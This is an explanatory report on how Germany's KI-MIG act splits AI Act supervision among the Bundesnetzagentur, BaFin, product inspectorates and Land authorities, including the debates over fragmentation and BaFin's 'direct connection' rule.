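# How Germany Divides AI Act Supervision between the Bundesnetzagentur, BaFin and Other Authorities

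## What the AI Act requires and what falls to the Bundesnetzagentur

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies directly in every member state, without having to be copied into national law. It leaves most enforcement to national authorities, which each member state must name.

Germany divided supervision of the AI Act in the KI-MIG, an act of 22 July 2026 whose long title translates roughly as the AI Market Surveillance and Innovation Promotion Act. Under it, the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that regulates telecommunications, energy, post and railways, supervises AI systems unless the act assigns them to another authority, which it often does. BaFin, the federal financial supervisor, takes over much of the AI in banks and insurance companies. Product inspectorates remain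 responsible for the products they already inspect. The Länder, Germany's 16 federal states, supervise their own public bodies and the media.

### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act sets stricter rules for AI systems that pose greater risks. It bans a short list of practices, including inferring employees' emotions at work (except for medical and safety purposes) and building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet. High-risk AI systems are legal but must meet the strictest requirements, which cover risk management, sound training data, technical documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Under separate transparency rules, chatbot providers must make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it.

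A system can be high-risk for two reasons. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that requires third-party assessment under the EU product laws listed in Annex I. Or it may serve a purpose in one of the eight areas of Annex III, which include biometrics, employment, credit scoring, policing, migration and justice. Most duties fall on the provider, who develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer, who uses the system under its own authority, has fewer duties.

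Article 70 requires every member state to name at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority. A market surveillance authority checks whether AI systems on the market or in use comply with the Act, and can order corrections or withdrawals and impose fines. A notifying authority authorises testing companies to assess systems before sale and reports those companies to the European Commission, after which they count as notified bodies. One of the market surveillance authorities must also act as the country's single point of contact.

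Article 99 caps fines for banned practices at 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The caps are 15 million euros or 3 per cent for most other breaches, and 7.5 million euros or 1 per cent for misleading an authority. Member states must add penalties for breaches of duties these caps don't cover. The KI-MIG sets fines of up to 50,000 euros for such breaches, for example when a deployer fails to explain to an affected person what part a high-risk system played in a decision.

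The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models on which others build chatbots and office tools, through its AI Office. If a German software company builds a recruitment tool on an American company's model, the AI Office supervises the model and a German authority supervises the tool. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the EU's 2026 amendment of the AI Act, concerns this division of supervision. In its November 2025 proposal, the Commission wanted the AI Office to also supervise systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model and systems inside very large online platforms and search engines.

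The Omnibus also changes the timetable. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and most other rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, with a further year for AI in Annex I products. The Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 at the latest for those under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. The binding dates for companies are those in the amended Article 113 of the AI Act, not those in the proposal.

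### The default rule and its exceptions

Germany was due to name its authorities by 2 August 2025 but did so almost a year late. The government sent its draft to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the Land governments, on 13 February 2026 and marked it as especially urgent. The draft reached the federal parliament on 9 March as the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). After a public hearing, the digital affairs committee recommended an amended version on 10 June, with the votes of the governing CDU/CSU and SPD, in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026). The Bundestag voted on 11 June, and the bill came before the Bundesrat on 10 July. The enacting formula mentions only the Bundestag's decision and omits the phrase used in statutes that need the Bundesrat's consent. The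 act took effect on 29 July, four days before the AI Act's original date of general application.

The central rule, § 2(1) of the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), makes the Bundesnetzagentur the market surveillance authority except where the act provides otherwise. Every system therefore has a supervisor, because the Bundesnetzagentur is responsible for any case that fits no exception. The government expected this to matter mainly for Annex III, where many areas had no existing authority to take on the work. The agency's announcement (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026) gives workers' management, critical infrastructure and education as examples.

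If a private logistics company buys software to rank job applications, the system is high-risk because recruitment is an Annex III use. The software developer is the provider and the logistics company is the deployer. The Bundesnetzagentur supervises both because none of the exceptions applies. The software is not part of a regulated product or used for a financial activity, and the logistics company is neither a public body nor a media business.

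The Bundesnetzagentur enforces all of the AI Act's rules on AI systems unless an exception makes another authority competent. If a vendor of recruitment software added a video module that claims to read candidates' emotions, the agency would investigate whether this was a banned practice. It would also step in if a company's recruitment chatbot posed as a human, or if the vendor had wrongly classed its product as not high-risk. The Bundestag print of the draft assigns bans, high-risk duties and transparency to whichever authority is competent under § 2, and the committee added the right to an explanation. An exception therefore transfers all of these responsibilities together. BaFin, for example, enforces the bans as well as the high-risk duties for the systems in its field.

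The exceptions fill seven paragraphs.

| Rule | Who supervises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| § 2(2) | The authority that already inspects the product under a law in Annex I, Section A | Software that reads X-rays, sold as a medical device |
| § 2(3) | BaFin, if the system has a direct connection with a regulated financial activity of a firm it supervises | A bank's credit-scoring system |
| § 2(4) | Another financial supervisor, if the firm is not under BaFin | A pricing tool at a small health insurer under Land supervision |
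| § 2(5) | The AI Market Surveillance Chamber, a three-member body at the Bundesnetzagentur that takes no instructions | A tool for examining asylum claims at the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees |
| § 2(6) | An authority under Land law, for public bodies of the Länder | An exam-marking system at a state school |
| § 2(7) | The Bundesnetzagentur, which needs the Finance Ministry's agreement before it enforces anything | A customs tool that picks import declarations for duty checks |
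| § 2(8) | An authority under Land law, for media providers' journalism and advertising | A broadcaster's synthetic newsreader |

Some systems fit more than one row, and the act sets an order of precedence for some of these overlaps. Every exception overrides the default. § 2(4) covers only firms outside BaFin's supervision, so it cannot overlap with § 2(3). § 2(5) applies subject to § 2(6), so a facial recognition system goes to the Chamber if the Federal Police use it and to a Land authority if a Land police force does.

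The other competence rules have no order of priority. A university hospital run by a Land is a public body, and it may well use AI that is also a medical device. § 2(2) then assigns supervision to the medical device authority, while § 2(6) assigns it to whichever authority the Land has named for its public bodies. The draft's explanatory memorandum describes § 2(6) as an exception from the Bundesnetzagentur's competence under § 2(1), and on that reading the medical device authority remains competent. Article 74(3) of the AI Act supports this reading because it makes the product authority competent unless a member state chooses another, and Germany did not.

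The government, however, justified § 2(6) on constitutional grounds, arguing that the Länder are states in their own right and that a federal authority may not supervise their public bodies. Where the product authority belongs to the Land, the Land can satisfy both arguments by giving one office both jobs. But where it is a federal authority, the two arguments lead to different supervisors. For radio equipment, for example, the product authority is the Bundesnetzagentur, so a Land ministry that uses AI-equipped radio devices could plausibly claim that its supervisor is either the Bundesnetzagentur or a Land authority.

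### Ties between the authorities

The KI-MIG connects all these bodies mainly through duties to inform and offers of help. The main coordinating body is the Coordination and Competence Centre (KoKIVO) at the Bundesnetzagentur. Under § 5, it provides expertise on complex decisions when other authorities request it, coordinates their work, and works towards uniform answers to legal questions that arise in every sector. The committee also allowed it to offer training and non-binding recommendations for inspections on its own initiative. According to the draft's explanatory memorandum, the centre has no power to issue instructions.

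§ 5 also allows the centre to set up a federal-Land committee on AI for federal and Land market surveillance authorities. The Bundestag committee's report describes the new committee's purpose as non-binding exchange, mainly about concrete inspection cases. This focus is sensible because authorities tend to discover that they read a rule differently only when they apply it to the same facts.

§ 6 makes the Bundesnetzagentur the single point of contact for the Commission, other member states and the public. It passes enquiries on, collects most of the reports that German authorities must send to Brussels, and must publish on its website which authority is responsible for what and how to reach it. The parliamentary committee suggested a matrix of competences so that companies could look up their supervisor. Some communication with the EU does not go through the Bundesnetzagentur. When a dangerous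 or non-compliant system has crossed a border, the Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health forwards the warning to the Commission and the other member states (§ 7), as it already does under many product laws. BaFin may report directly to EU bodies where legal reasons prevent it from going through the Bundesnetzagentur.

The authorities must cooperate and share observations that could matter to one another (§ 9(1)). When an inspection or measure affects the fields of several authorities, they must also tell each other what they intend to do, but they need not agree on it (§ 9(2)). Each authority imposes fines in its own field (§ 17(1)), so BaFin sets the fine for a bank and the Bundesnetzagentur sets the fine for a logistics company, both within the ceilings of Article 99 of the AI Act.

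For the public, the important provision is § 8, which makes the Bundesnetzagentur the central complaints office. Suppose a bank's scoring system turns down a woman's loan application, and she suspects that it marks down people with foreign names. She writes to her Land's market surveillance office, which inspects machines and toys. That office has no competence for credit scoring, so it must forward her letter to the Bundesnetzagentur, where the complaints office determines which authority is responsible. BaFin supervises systems directly connected with a regulated financial activity, which includes a bank's credit scoring, so the complaints office forwards the letter to BaFin, and the Bundesnetzagentur must tell the woman where it has gone. Because she alleges discrimination, the complaint may also concern one of the bodies that protect fundamental rights under Article 77 of the AI Act.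 According to the draft's reasons, the office would send it there too. If she had written to BaFin first, BaFin would have kept the case and sent the Bundesnetzagentur a copy.

So she does not need to know the table above, as the government intended. She may have to wait, because § 8 sets no deadline for any of these steps. Once she has heard about the transfer, she also has no right under § 8 to learn the result. The Green parliamentary group asked for binding time limits and a way to track one's case, but the committee rejected its resolution. § 8 also has no rule for cases where BaFin concludes that the Bundesnetzagentur was wrong to send it the letter.

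### The charge of fragmentation

That last gap illustrates, on a small scale, the main criticism of the German model, which is that many authorities will apply the same regulation and nobody can make them apply it consistently. In its opinion on the draft, the Nationaler Normenkontrollrat, an independent council that reviews the cost of federal legislation, found the government's reasoning understandable but recommended a fundamental review of how Germany organises market surveillance and data protection. The review would aim to counter fragmented supervision and inefficient duplication. In committee, the AfD counted six federal and 16 Land authorities sharing responsibility. The Greens, on the opposite side politically, complained that competences were unclear.

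BaFin and the Bundesnetzagentur could disagree about whether the same method is an AI system under Article 3. Logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, can score borrowers and rank job applicants equally well. If BaFin decided that a plain version of it was not an AI system and the Bundesnetzagentur decided that it was, a bank could score borrowers without being subject to the AI Act, while an employer using the same mathematics would face the full set of high-risk duties. The coordination centre could invite both authorities to a meeting and publish a recommendation, but either authority could keep its original interpretation.

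Critics often contrast this with the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. Its consistency mechanism lets the European Data Protection Board, where the national data protection authorities sit, settle certain disputes between authorities of different member states by binding decision. The AI Act also has a binding step at that level. Under Article 81, the Commission decides whether one country's measure against an AI system was justified if another country objects. The KI-MIG has no comparable procedure for disagreements between authorities within Germany. Courts will resolve some of them, but only one case at a time and after a company or another affected party sues.

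The government replies that the alternative would have been worse for companies. A manufacturer of medical devices already deals with an inspectorate that knows its products, and a second authority for the AI inside them would have created the duplication that critics fear. The Bundesnetzagentur describes a "hybrid" approach in which companies keep the contacts they know, and points out that the Länder may delegate supervision of AI systems to it. For most firms this is a good argument. A company usually deals with one supervisor, and whether that supervisor understands lifts or insurance will matter to it more often than whether other authorities interpret Article 3 the same way. The argument is weaker for businesses that sell one AI product to several sectors.

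The government considered a single authority for all AI systems, possibly created by a treaty between the federation and the Länder, but rejected it mainly because the process could not be finished by the implementation deadline. That deadline had already passed half a year before the government gave this reason, and the reason grows weaker with every year the act is in force. In the draft, the government also argued that data protection authorities should not supervise police AI, warning of unclear boundaries, diverging interpretations and competition for scarce AI specialists. All three objections also apply to the division among product inspectorates, BaFin and the Länder, but there the government accepted these drawbacks in exchange for sector expertise and relied on the coordination centre to limit them.

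Planned spending on the centre is small. The Bundestag print estimates that the act will cost all administrations about 49 million euros a year, of which roughly 33 million fall on the Länder and their municipalities and 16 million on the federation. The Bundesnetzagentur is to receive 43 new posts. Within these totals, the centre's own staff account for some 433,000 euros and 6,400 working hours a year, or about four full-time people, not counting the outside experts it is meant to draw on. The cooperation duties of § 9 cost far more, at 6.9 million euros a year, and the Länder bear most of that as well. These estimates are uncertain because the authorities had few comparable tasks to go by, and the figure for the Länder is extrapolated from those that took part in a survey, which together carry out about three quarters of all Land market surveillance. The Normenkontrollrat wants the Federal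 Statistical Office to measure the real costs soon.

Section 19 of the act requires two evaluations, each followed by a government report to the Bundestag. The first, due by the end of January 2028, covers the authorities' early experiences and their cooperation. The second, due by the end of July 2029, covers the effectiveness of the whole structure and must include the views of companies, consumer organisations and the authorities themselves. The draft had mentioned only an evaluation after three years, and only in its explanatory memorandum. The committee wrote it into the act and added the earlier one after 18 months. In an accompanying resolution, the committee also asked for further work towards a "one-stop shop", within the limits of the federal system.

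The first evaluation may come too early. If the Annex III duties begin in December 2027, as the Commission proposed, it will cover less than two months of high-risk supervision, and most of its evidence will concern bans, transparency and the forwarding of complaints. Conflicts over what counts as high-risk, where diverging interpretations would do the most harm, are more likely to appear in the second evaluation.

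## Which AI systems in finance fall to BaFin

BaFin has supervised Germany's banks, insurers and securities markets since 2002. It licenses financial companies, checks whether they hold enough capital and control their risks, and can demand the dismissal of managers or withdraw a licence. Market surveillance under the AI Act is a different task because it concerns individual AI systems rather than the soundness of the companies that use them. § 2(3) of the KI-MIG gives BaFin this task only for AI closely connected to finance, so the Bundesnetzagentur oversees most of a bank's other AI.

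### The conditions in § 2(3)

BaFin is responsible for an AI system if a company it supervises markets the system, puts it into service or uses it, and if the system has a direct connection with a regulated financial activity. The company must also belong to one of the 25 categories in the statutory list published in the Bundesgesetzblatt. These include banks, insurers, payment institutions, securities firms, fund managers, crypto service providers and crowdfunding platforms. A less familiar entry is the Pensions-Sicherungs-Verein, a mutual association that pays company pensions when an employer becomes insolvent.

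The act does not define a regulated financial activity. The term most naturally means business that financial law regulates, such as lending, taking deposits or writing insurance. If a bank rents out spare offices and uses AI to sort enquiries from prospective tenants, the Bundesnetzagentur, not BaFin, supervises that tool.

The act does not define "direct connection". In the explanatory memorandum to the draft, the government gave two examples from Annex III: systems that assess people's creditworthiness, and systems for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. It added that there could be others but named none. In its reply to the Bundesrat, the federal government (Bundesregierung 2026) gave software for recruiting or selecting staff as a counterexample. Neither document binds a court, but German courts consult such materials where the wording of a statute is open to interpretation.

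### What EU law requires

Article 74(6) of the AI Act covers high-risk systems that financial institutions regulated by EU financial services law place on the market, put into service or use. It makes the institutions' national financial supervisor the market surveillance authority in so far as the system has a "direct connection" with the financial services they provide. Article 74(7) allows a member state to choose another authority in appropriate circumstances if the state ensures coordination. Germany could have used this option to give even credit scoring to the Bundesnetzagentur, but it chose not to.

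Germany went further than Article 74(6) in two ways. The government deliberately included companies that BaFin supervises under purely national law, and § 2(3) covers AI systems generally, while the EU rule covers only high-risk ones. Article 74(6) does not apply to car insurance pricing, for example, because that is not an Annex III use. Under § 2(3), however, BaFin can intervene if a car insurer's sales chatbot is passed off as human. The broader wording looks intentional, because the same paragraph limits BaFin to "high-risk AI systems" at the VBL, the pension institution for public employees.

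According to Recital 158 of the AI Act, financial supervisors have this role so that the Act is enforced coherently with EU financial law, whose rules on governance and risk management already apply when a bank uses AI. The recital refers to AI systems that supervised financial institutions provide or use, but does not mention a direct connection to financial services.

### Banks and brokers with other supervisors

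The European Central Bank directly supervises Germany's largest banks, including Deutsche Bank and Commerzbank. It has no market surveillance tasks under the AI Act, so § 2(3) makes BaFin responsible for AI directly connected to these banks' financial services, such as credit scoring. Under Article 74(7), BaFin must tell the ECB without delay about any findings that could matter for banking supervision.

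The act has a similar rule for issuers of significant asset-referenced tokens, which are crypto tokens that track the value of other assets, such as a basket of currencies. The European Banking Authority can take over supervision of these issuers, but it has no role under the AI Act either. BaFin remains responsible for their AI as long as they have their place of business in Germany.

Under § 2(4), if BaFin does not supervise a financial institution, the market surveillance authority is the body that supervises it by statute or by agreement with BaFin. The memorandum describes this as a rule for high-risk systems, but the enacted text, which prevails, covers all AI systems.

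On its own, this rule might have made chambers of commerce and local trade offices AI authorities, because they supervise many insurance, investment and loan intermediaries. These intermediaries work under the Gewerbeordnung, Germany's general trade law. The Bundestag committee therefore excluded them from § 2(4) and explained that the Bundesnetzagentur is responsible for their AI. For example, the Bundesnetzagentur supervises an independent broker's chatbot that recommends a life policy, even though BaFin supervises an insurer's chatbot that recommends the same policy.

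The savings banks, or Sparkassen, are a harder case because two rules could apply to them and the act does not specify which takes precedence. Germany has more than 300 savings banks, most of them public-law institutions of municipalities. § 2(3) applies because BaFin supervises them as banks. But § 2(6), the rule for public bodies of the Länder, uses a definition from data protection law that includes public-law institutions of municipalities. BaFin has the stronger claim, at least for high-risk systems, because Article 74(6) designates the financial supervisor and Germany did not use the option to deviate. The constitutional objection to federal supervision of Land bodies is also weak here, since BaFin already supervises these banks under federal banking law.

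The same problem arises with fines, because § 17(2) exempts public bodies under the same definition. On a literal reading, a savings bank would be exempt from a fine that a private competitor would have to pay. Data protection law largely avoids this result by treating public enterprises as private ones insofar as they compete in the market. A court could apply the same idea here, but the KI-MIG does not refer to the data protection rule.

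### From credit scoring to bought-in scores

The rule gives clear answers for the most common systems and less clear ones for risk models and products from outside suppliers.

| AI system | Who supervises | What the answer rests on |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's credit scoring of consumers | BaFin | The text, with the memorandum confirming the direct connection |
| An insurer's pricing of life and health policies | BaFin | The text, with the memorandum confirming the direct connection |
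| The same bank's CV screening | Bundesnetzagentur | The word "direct" and the government's reply to the Bundesrat |
| The same bank's internal risk model | Probably BaFin | Inference |
| A bank's use of scoring software from an unlisted vendor | BaFin | The text |
| That vendor's own duties as provider | BaFin or the Bundesnetzagentur | Inference, because the text and the memorandum point in different directions |
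| A credit bureau's system for producing scores that banks buy | Probably the Bundesnetzagentur | Inference from the list of companies |

The Bundesrat placed risk management among the uses with a rather indirect connection, and the government did not mention it in its reply. But an internal risk model that estimates how much a bank would lose on its loans in a recession is much closer to lending than personnel software is. EU capital rules also require banks that calculate their capital from their own credit ratings to use those ratings when approving loans. Once a model influences decisions about individual customers, it is hard to separate from credit scoring. BaFin is therefore the more likely supervisor.

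For many of these models, it will make little practical difference which authority supervises them. Under Recital 58 of the AI Act, systems for calculating the capital requirements of banks and insurers should not count as high-risk, so the supervisor of a model used only for that purpose has few AI Act duties to enforce.

Purchased software is a bigger problem. Suppose a bank buys a scoring system from a technology company that is not on the list, and the system disadvantages some applicants because of poor training data. BaFin can act against the bank as deployer, but only the vendor can repair the system. § 2(3) ties BaFin's competence to AI systems that a listed company uses, which suggests that BaFin may also give orders to the vendor. However, the government wrote in the memorandum that BaFin should be the authority for the listed institutions, which do not include the vendor. Under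 this narrower reading, the Bundesnetzagentur would supervise the vendor. This reading is more practical if the vendor also sells to online shops that let customers pay later, because a single authority would then examine the product's design and documentation.

A bank may also buy only the finished scores from a credit bureau such as Schufa, which runs the AI system itself. Credit bureaus are not on the list. The "data reporting services" that it includes handle reports of securities trades. The Bundesnetzagentur would therefore supervise the bureau, unless receiving a score counts as using the system that produced it. If the bank feeds the score into an AI system of its own, BaFin supervises that system. An applicant who suspects discrimination may then need both authorities to find out where it arose.

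### The dispute over "direct"

On 27 March 2026, the Bundesrat proposed deleting the word "direct" from § 2(3) and (4). It argued that financial companies use AI for everything from chatbots to controlling and personnel, and that it was unclear who would supervise the uses in between. It cited recital 158, which gives risk management and governance as reasons for involving financial supervisors. It also noted that § 2(2), the rule for product authorities, does not require the connection to be direct.

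The Bundesrat also asked the government to examine whether the rule would create two supervisory structures inside one bank. Banks and authorities would constantly have to ask what each system was for, which could discourage innovation in a fast-changing field and lead to bureaucratic checks. The Deutsche Kreditwirtschaft's *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung* (2026), a letter from the banking associations on the scope of BaFin's competence, also pointed out that the Bundesnetzagentur would supervise AI in personnel departments. It is easy to see why a bank would prefer a single supervisor, since it can manage the risks of all its AI under one company-wide framework.

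The Bundesregierung rejected the change. It argued that BaFin would have had to build expertise far from its core task, and that the use of AI alone was no reason to abandon established responsibilities. It saw no duplication of supervision, because either BaFin or the Bundesnetzagentur would be responsible for any given system. It expected most cases to be clear and said borderline ones would probably be settled quickly in practice. It also pointed to Article 74(6), which expressly requires a direct connection.

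The word "direct", whose origin the Bundesrat had found unclear, comes from Article 74(6). That article assigns certain systems to the financial supervisor unless a member state chooses otherwise, but it does not require Germany to limit BaFin to those systems. Article 70 generally lets member states choose the authority for a bank's other systems, and Germany had already used this freedom to give BaFin responsibility for systems that are not high-risk. Keeping "direct" was therefore a political choice, and the government needed practical reasons for it.

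Some of its practical reasons are weak. By its own account in the memorandum, workplace AI was one of the areas without existing supervisory structures, so giving a bank's recruitment software to BaFin would hardly have displaced an experienced authority. The reply about double structures also doesn't address the Bundesrat's concern, which was that one bank would have two supervisors, not that one system would. The better argument is that recruitment software poses similar risks in a bank and in a logistics company. With the Bundesnetzagentur supervising both, job applicants can expect the law to be interpreted the same way at either employer.

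The Bundesrat's amendment would not have ended the uncertainty either, because even without the word "direct", the authorities would have had to decide whether recruitment has some connection with lending. Only a rule covering every AI system in a supervised company would have removed the question, and the Bundesrat merely suggested this as a possibility. The concern about risk management is also less serious than it sounds, because BaFin can still use its powers under banking and insurance law to object to a poorly managed risk model, even if the AI Act gives it no authority over that model.

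The government's confidence about borderline cases is less convincing. Under § 12, the Bundesnetzagentur can advise public bodies on whether a particular system counts as AI or as high-risk, but a private bank has no comparable right to advice on its case, or to a binding decision on which authority supervises it.

### Orders, costs and cybersecurity under BaFin

Normally, a company that files an objection or a lawsuit against an official order does not have to comply until the dispute is over. Under § 11(7), this protection does not apply to BaFin's market surveillance orders or to the coercive penalties that enforce them. If BaFin tells a bank to switch off its scoring system, the bank must do so immediately unless a court grants urgent relief. An online shop that receives the same order from the Bundesnetzagentur can keep using the software while its objection is pending, unless the agency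 orders immediate enforcement. § 11(7) does not cover fines, which follow a separate procedure.

The government justified the stricter rule by saying that public confidence in financial markets is sensitive and that most BaFin orders under other laws already take effect immediately. The second reason, consistency, is more convincing. A faulty scoring system will rarely shake confidence in a bank, but BaFin may well have to deal with the same system under both banking law and the AI Act.

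Financial companies also pay for this supervision. Article 4 of the implementing act, which amends BaFin's funding rules, requires a company to reimburse the cost of inspecting its AI systems, including the cost of outside helpers. BaFin assigns its other AI Act costs to the banking or insurance sector and recovers them through levies on that sector's companies. Article 4 does not link a company's share to its use of AI, so an insurer that uses none may still contribute. The federal budget is to fund the Bundesnetzagentur's new posts.

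Under BaFin's own secrecy rules, its staff and contractors may not disclose or exploit business secrets without authorisation, even after they leave (§ 9(6)). They may pass information to authorities that need it for their work under the AI Act, to the ECB, and to the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, for banking supervision. German recipients must also keep the information secret. Foreign bodies may receive it only if their staff have comparable duties of confidentiality (§ 9(7)). BaFin can therefore tell the Bundesnetzagentur about a defect in a vendor's scoring software without making a bank's secrets public.

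BaFin writes its own criteria for testing the cybersecurity of high-risk AI (§ 10(2)), but it needs the agreement of the Bundesnetzagentur and of the authority for the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. Until Germany names that authority, the Federal Office for Information Security fills the role. In the memorandum, the other two authorities write the criteria with BaFin's agreement, but the enacted text takes precedence. BaFin needs nobody's agreement to apply DORA, the EU regulation on IT security and resilience in finance. A bank's scoring system may therefore have to pass tests under both BaFin's AI criteria and DORA.

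This arrangement seems to leave out large insurance brokers. The general criteria of the Bundesnetzagentur and its partner authority do not apply to them because DORA treats them as financial entities. BaFin's criteria do not apply either, because they cover only its own market surveillance under § 2(3), which excludes brokers. The AI Act's cybersecurity duties still apply to any high-risk system the brokers use, but the Bundesnetzagentur would have to check compliance without either set of criteria.

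In an interview announced in PwC's *KI-Systeme des Finanzsektors werden ab sofort überwacht* (2026), BaFin's expert Jens Obermöller said when the act took effect that BaFin would not check every AI system in every financial company, because the AI Act calls for market surveillance rather than continuous supervision. According to usd's *Bafin to Supervise AI in the Financial Sector* (2026), BaFin still intends to align this work closely with its regular supervision of financial companies. That is easiest at smaller banks and insurers, where BaFin does both jobs. At the largest banks, the ECB does much of the regular supervision, so BaFin will depend more on the two authorities sharing information.

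## Medical devices, machinery and other products, and who authorises their testers

BaFin's competence depends on which company uses an AI system and what for, whereas competence for regulated products depends on the type of product. Under § 2(2) of the KI-MIG, the authority that already inspects a product under an EU law in Annex I, Section A also supervises the AI connected with it. Section A listed twelve laws until machinery was removed in July 2026. The remaining eleven cover toys, recreational craft, lifts, equipment for explosive atmospheres, radio equipment, pressure equipment, cableways, protective equipment, gas appliances, medical devices and laboratory diagnostics.

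### Who inspects which product

§ 2(2) refers to the authorities that federal or Land law has already designated but does not name them, so a manufacturer has to find its authority in the law that covers its product.

| Product | Who inspects it, and now its AI | German law |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Land authorities | Medizinprodukterecht-Durchführungsgesetz |
| Radio equipment | Bundesnetzagentur | Funkanlagengesetz |
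| Toys | Land authorities | Produktsicherheitsgesetz |
| Lifts | Land authorities | Produktsicherheitsgesetz |

The BfArM, a federal agency, evaluates reports of serious incidents involving medical devices, but the Länder do most of the inspections. The Bundesnetzagentur supervises the AI in a smartphone's radio module as a product authority, while the 16 Länder share that task for toys, lifts and most medical devices.

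The wording of § 2(2) is broad and applies to AI systems "connected with" such products. In the Bundestag print of the draft, the government described the rule more narrowly, as covering AI that is itself a regulated product or a safety component of one. Under either reading, the Bundesnetzagentur supervises a lift manufacturer's recruitment software.

A talking doll is harder to assign to an authority. Its chatbot is not a safety component, and children play with the doll rather than the chatbot. But the government justified § 2(2) by arguing that nobody can judge the risk of an AI system separately from the product it is built into, and it gave toys as an example. The toy inspectorate is therefore the more likely supervisor. If the doll connects to the internet by Wi-Fi, it is also radio equipment, and § 2(2) then points to the Bundesnetzagentur as well. In 2017 the agency banned the doll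 "My Friend Cayla" under telecommunications law as a concealed listening device. The KI-MIG has no rule for products under two Section A laws, so the two authorities would have to inform each other and agree on how to supervise the doll.

Whether a company's challenge suspends an order also depends on the product. Under § 11(7), an objection or lawsuit does not suspend an order about AI in products to which § 36(1) of the radio equipment act or § 45(5) of the medical devices act applies. That provision does not mention toys or lifts.

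### Vehicles, aircraft and trains

Section B of Annex I to the AI Act lists the laws on cars, tractors, motorcycles, aircraft, trains and ships' equipment. In these sectors, an authority usually approves a type of vehicle or component under detailed technical rules before anyone may sell it. The EU did not want to add a second set of duties to those rules, so Article 2(2) exempts high-risk AI in Section B products from nearly all of the Act. Articles 102 to 109 instead require the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new technical rules for each sector.

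A market surveillance authority for the AI Act would have almost nothing to enforce against an automatic braking system, and § 2(2) does not create an authority for such systems. The Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) approves vehicle types and checks vehicles on the market under vehicle law, so any list of German AI Act authorities that includes it is wrong.

The draft's explanatory memorandum may have encouraged the mistake. In one passage, the government described § 2(2) as covering Annex I products, without limiting these to Section A. In another, it wrote that authorities for Section B products, such as motor vehicles, could take on AI Act tasks if the EU passed relevant legislation. The text in the Bundesgesetzblatt refers only to Section A, so the KBA would need a change to that list or a new German provision to take on such tasks.

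The exemption covers only AI that is high-risk because of the product. A car's voice assistant with no safety function must still meet the transparency rules, and the Bundesnetzagentur supervises it under the default rule.

### Machinery after the Digital Omnibus

Machinery was the first entry in Section A, and under the original plan the Land inspectorates that check machines would also have enforced the AI Act's high-risk duties for them. The Digital Omnibus changed this. The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, is dated 8 July 2026 and appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online edition of the law, the regulation entered into force on 27 July, two days before the KI-MIG.

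The Omnibus moves the EU's Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B. Recital 42, quoted in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* by the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, justifies the move by the sector's specific nature and the need for simpler rules. EUROGIP expects that manufacturers will in principle no longer need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

The Bundestag voted on the KI-MIG before the Omnibus was final and did not change § 2(2). It did not need to, because § 2(2) refers to Section A without specifying a version, whereas the provisions on fines in § 15 expressly refer to the AI Act as it stood on 13 June 2024. The natural reading is that § 2(2) refers to Section A as amended. On that reading, the machinery inspectorates never became AI Act authorities for machinery, because machinery had left Section A by the time the KI-MIG took effect.

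When a factory robot has an AI camera that stops the arm if someone comes too close, the inspectorate can examine the robot under machinery law and take it off the market if it is unsafe. But the inspectorate cannot demand the AI Act's documentation on training data or impose the AI Act's fines. The Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, does however require a notified body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning.

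More detailed requirements are to follow by delegated act, which is legislation the Commission adopts under powers from Parliament and Council. According to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must write the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, together with duties on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The inspectorate could then ask about the robot's training data, but under machinery law and with that law's sanctions. In the meantime, manufacturers may use harmonised standards under the AI Act to show compliance with the Machinery Regulation.

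Accounts of the deadline differ slightly. The Bundestag committee wrote in June that the Commission had to adopt the delegated act by 2 August 2028. According to the commentary, under recital 42 the new rules should already apply by that date, and the Bavarian business association vbw gives the same reading in its *Handlungshilfe zum Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If the Commission is late, the robot would be subject to the general safety rules for machines, but not to the specific AI requirements that a medical device has to meet from August 2028.

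Some AI in machines stays under the AI Act. For example, forklift software that rates drivers' performance is high-risk because it is used in employment, an Annex III area, and machinery's move to Section B does not change that. The Bundesnetzagentur supervises the software, while the Land inspectorate checks the forklift's brakes.

The inspectorates keep the help the draft promised them. They can ask the coordination centre for advice on AI in machines (§ 5). Under § 7(3), the Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (BAuA) contributes specialist knowledge, which it also offers to manufacturers, operators and standards bodies. This support covers lifts, pressure equipment, protective equipment, gas appliances and equipment for explosive atmospheres, but not toys, radio equipment or medical devices. The BAuA is to receive five posts for forwarding cross-border warnings, costing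 just under €1 million a year.

The Bundesrat partly anticipated this problem in March, when it asked that the centre also support authorities whose responsibility for AI came from Section B, perhaps only at a later date. The Bundesregierung rejected the change as unnecessary because the centre already served every authority competent under the KI-MIG. Ten weeks later, the committee had to add the machinery inspectorates by name because they were about to lose their competence under that law. The KBA and the aviation authorities still have no such right to the centre's expertise.

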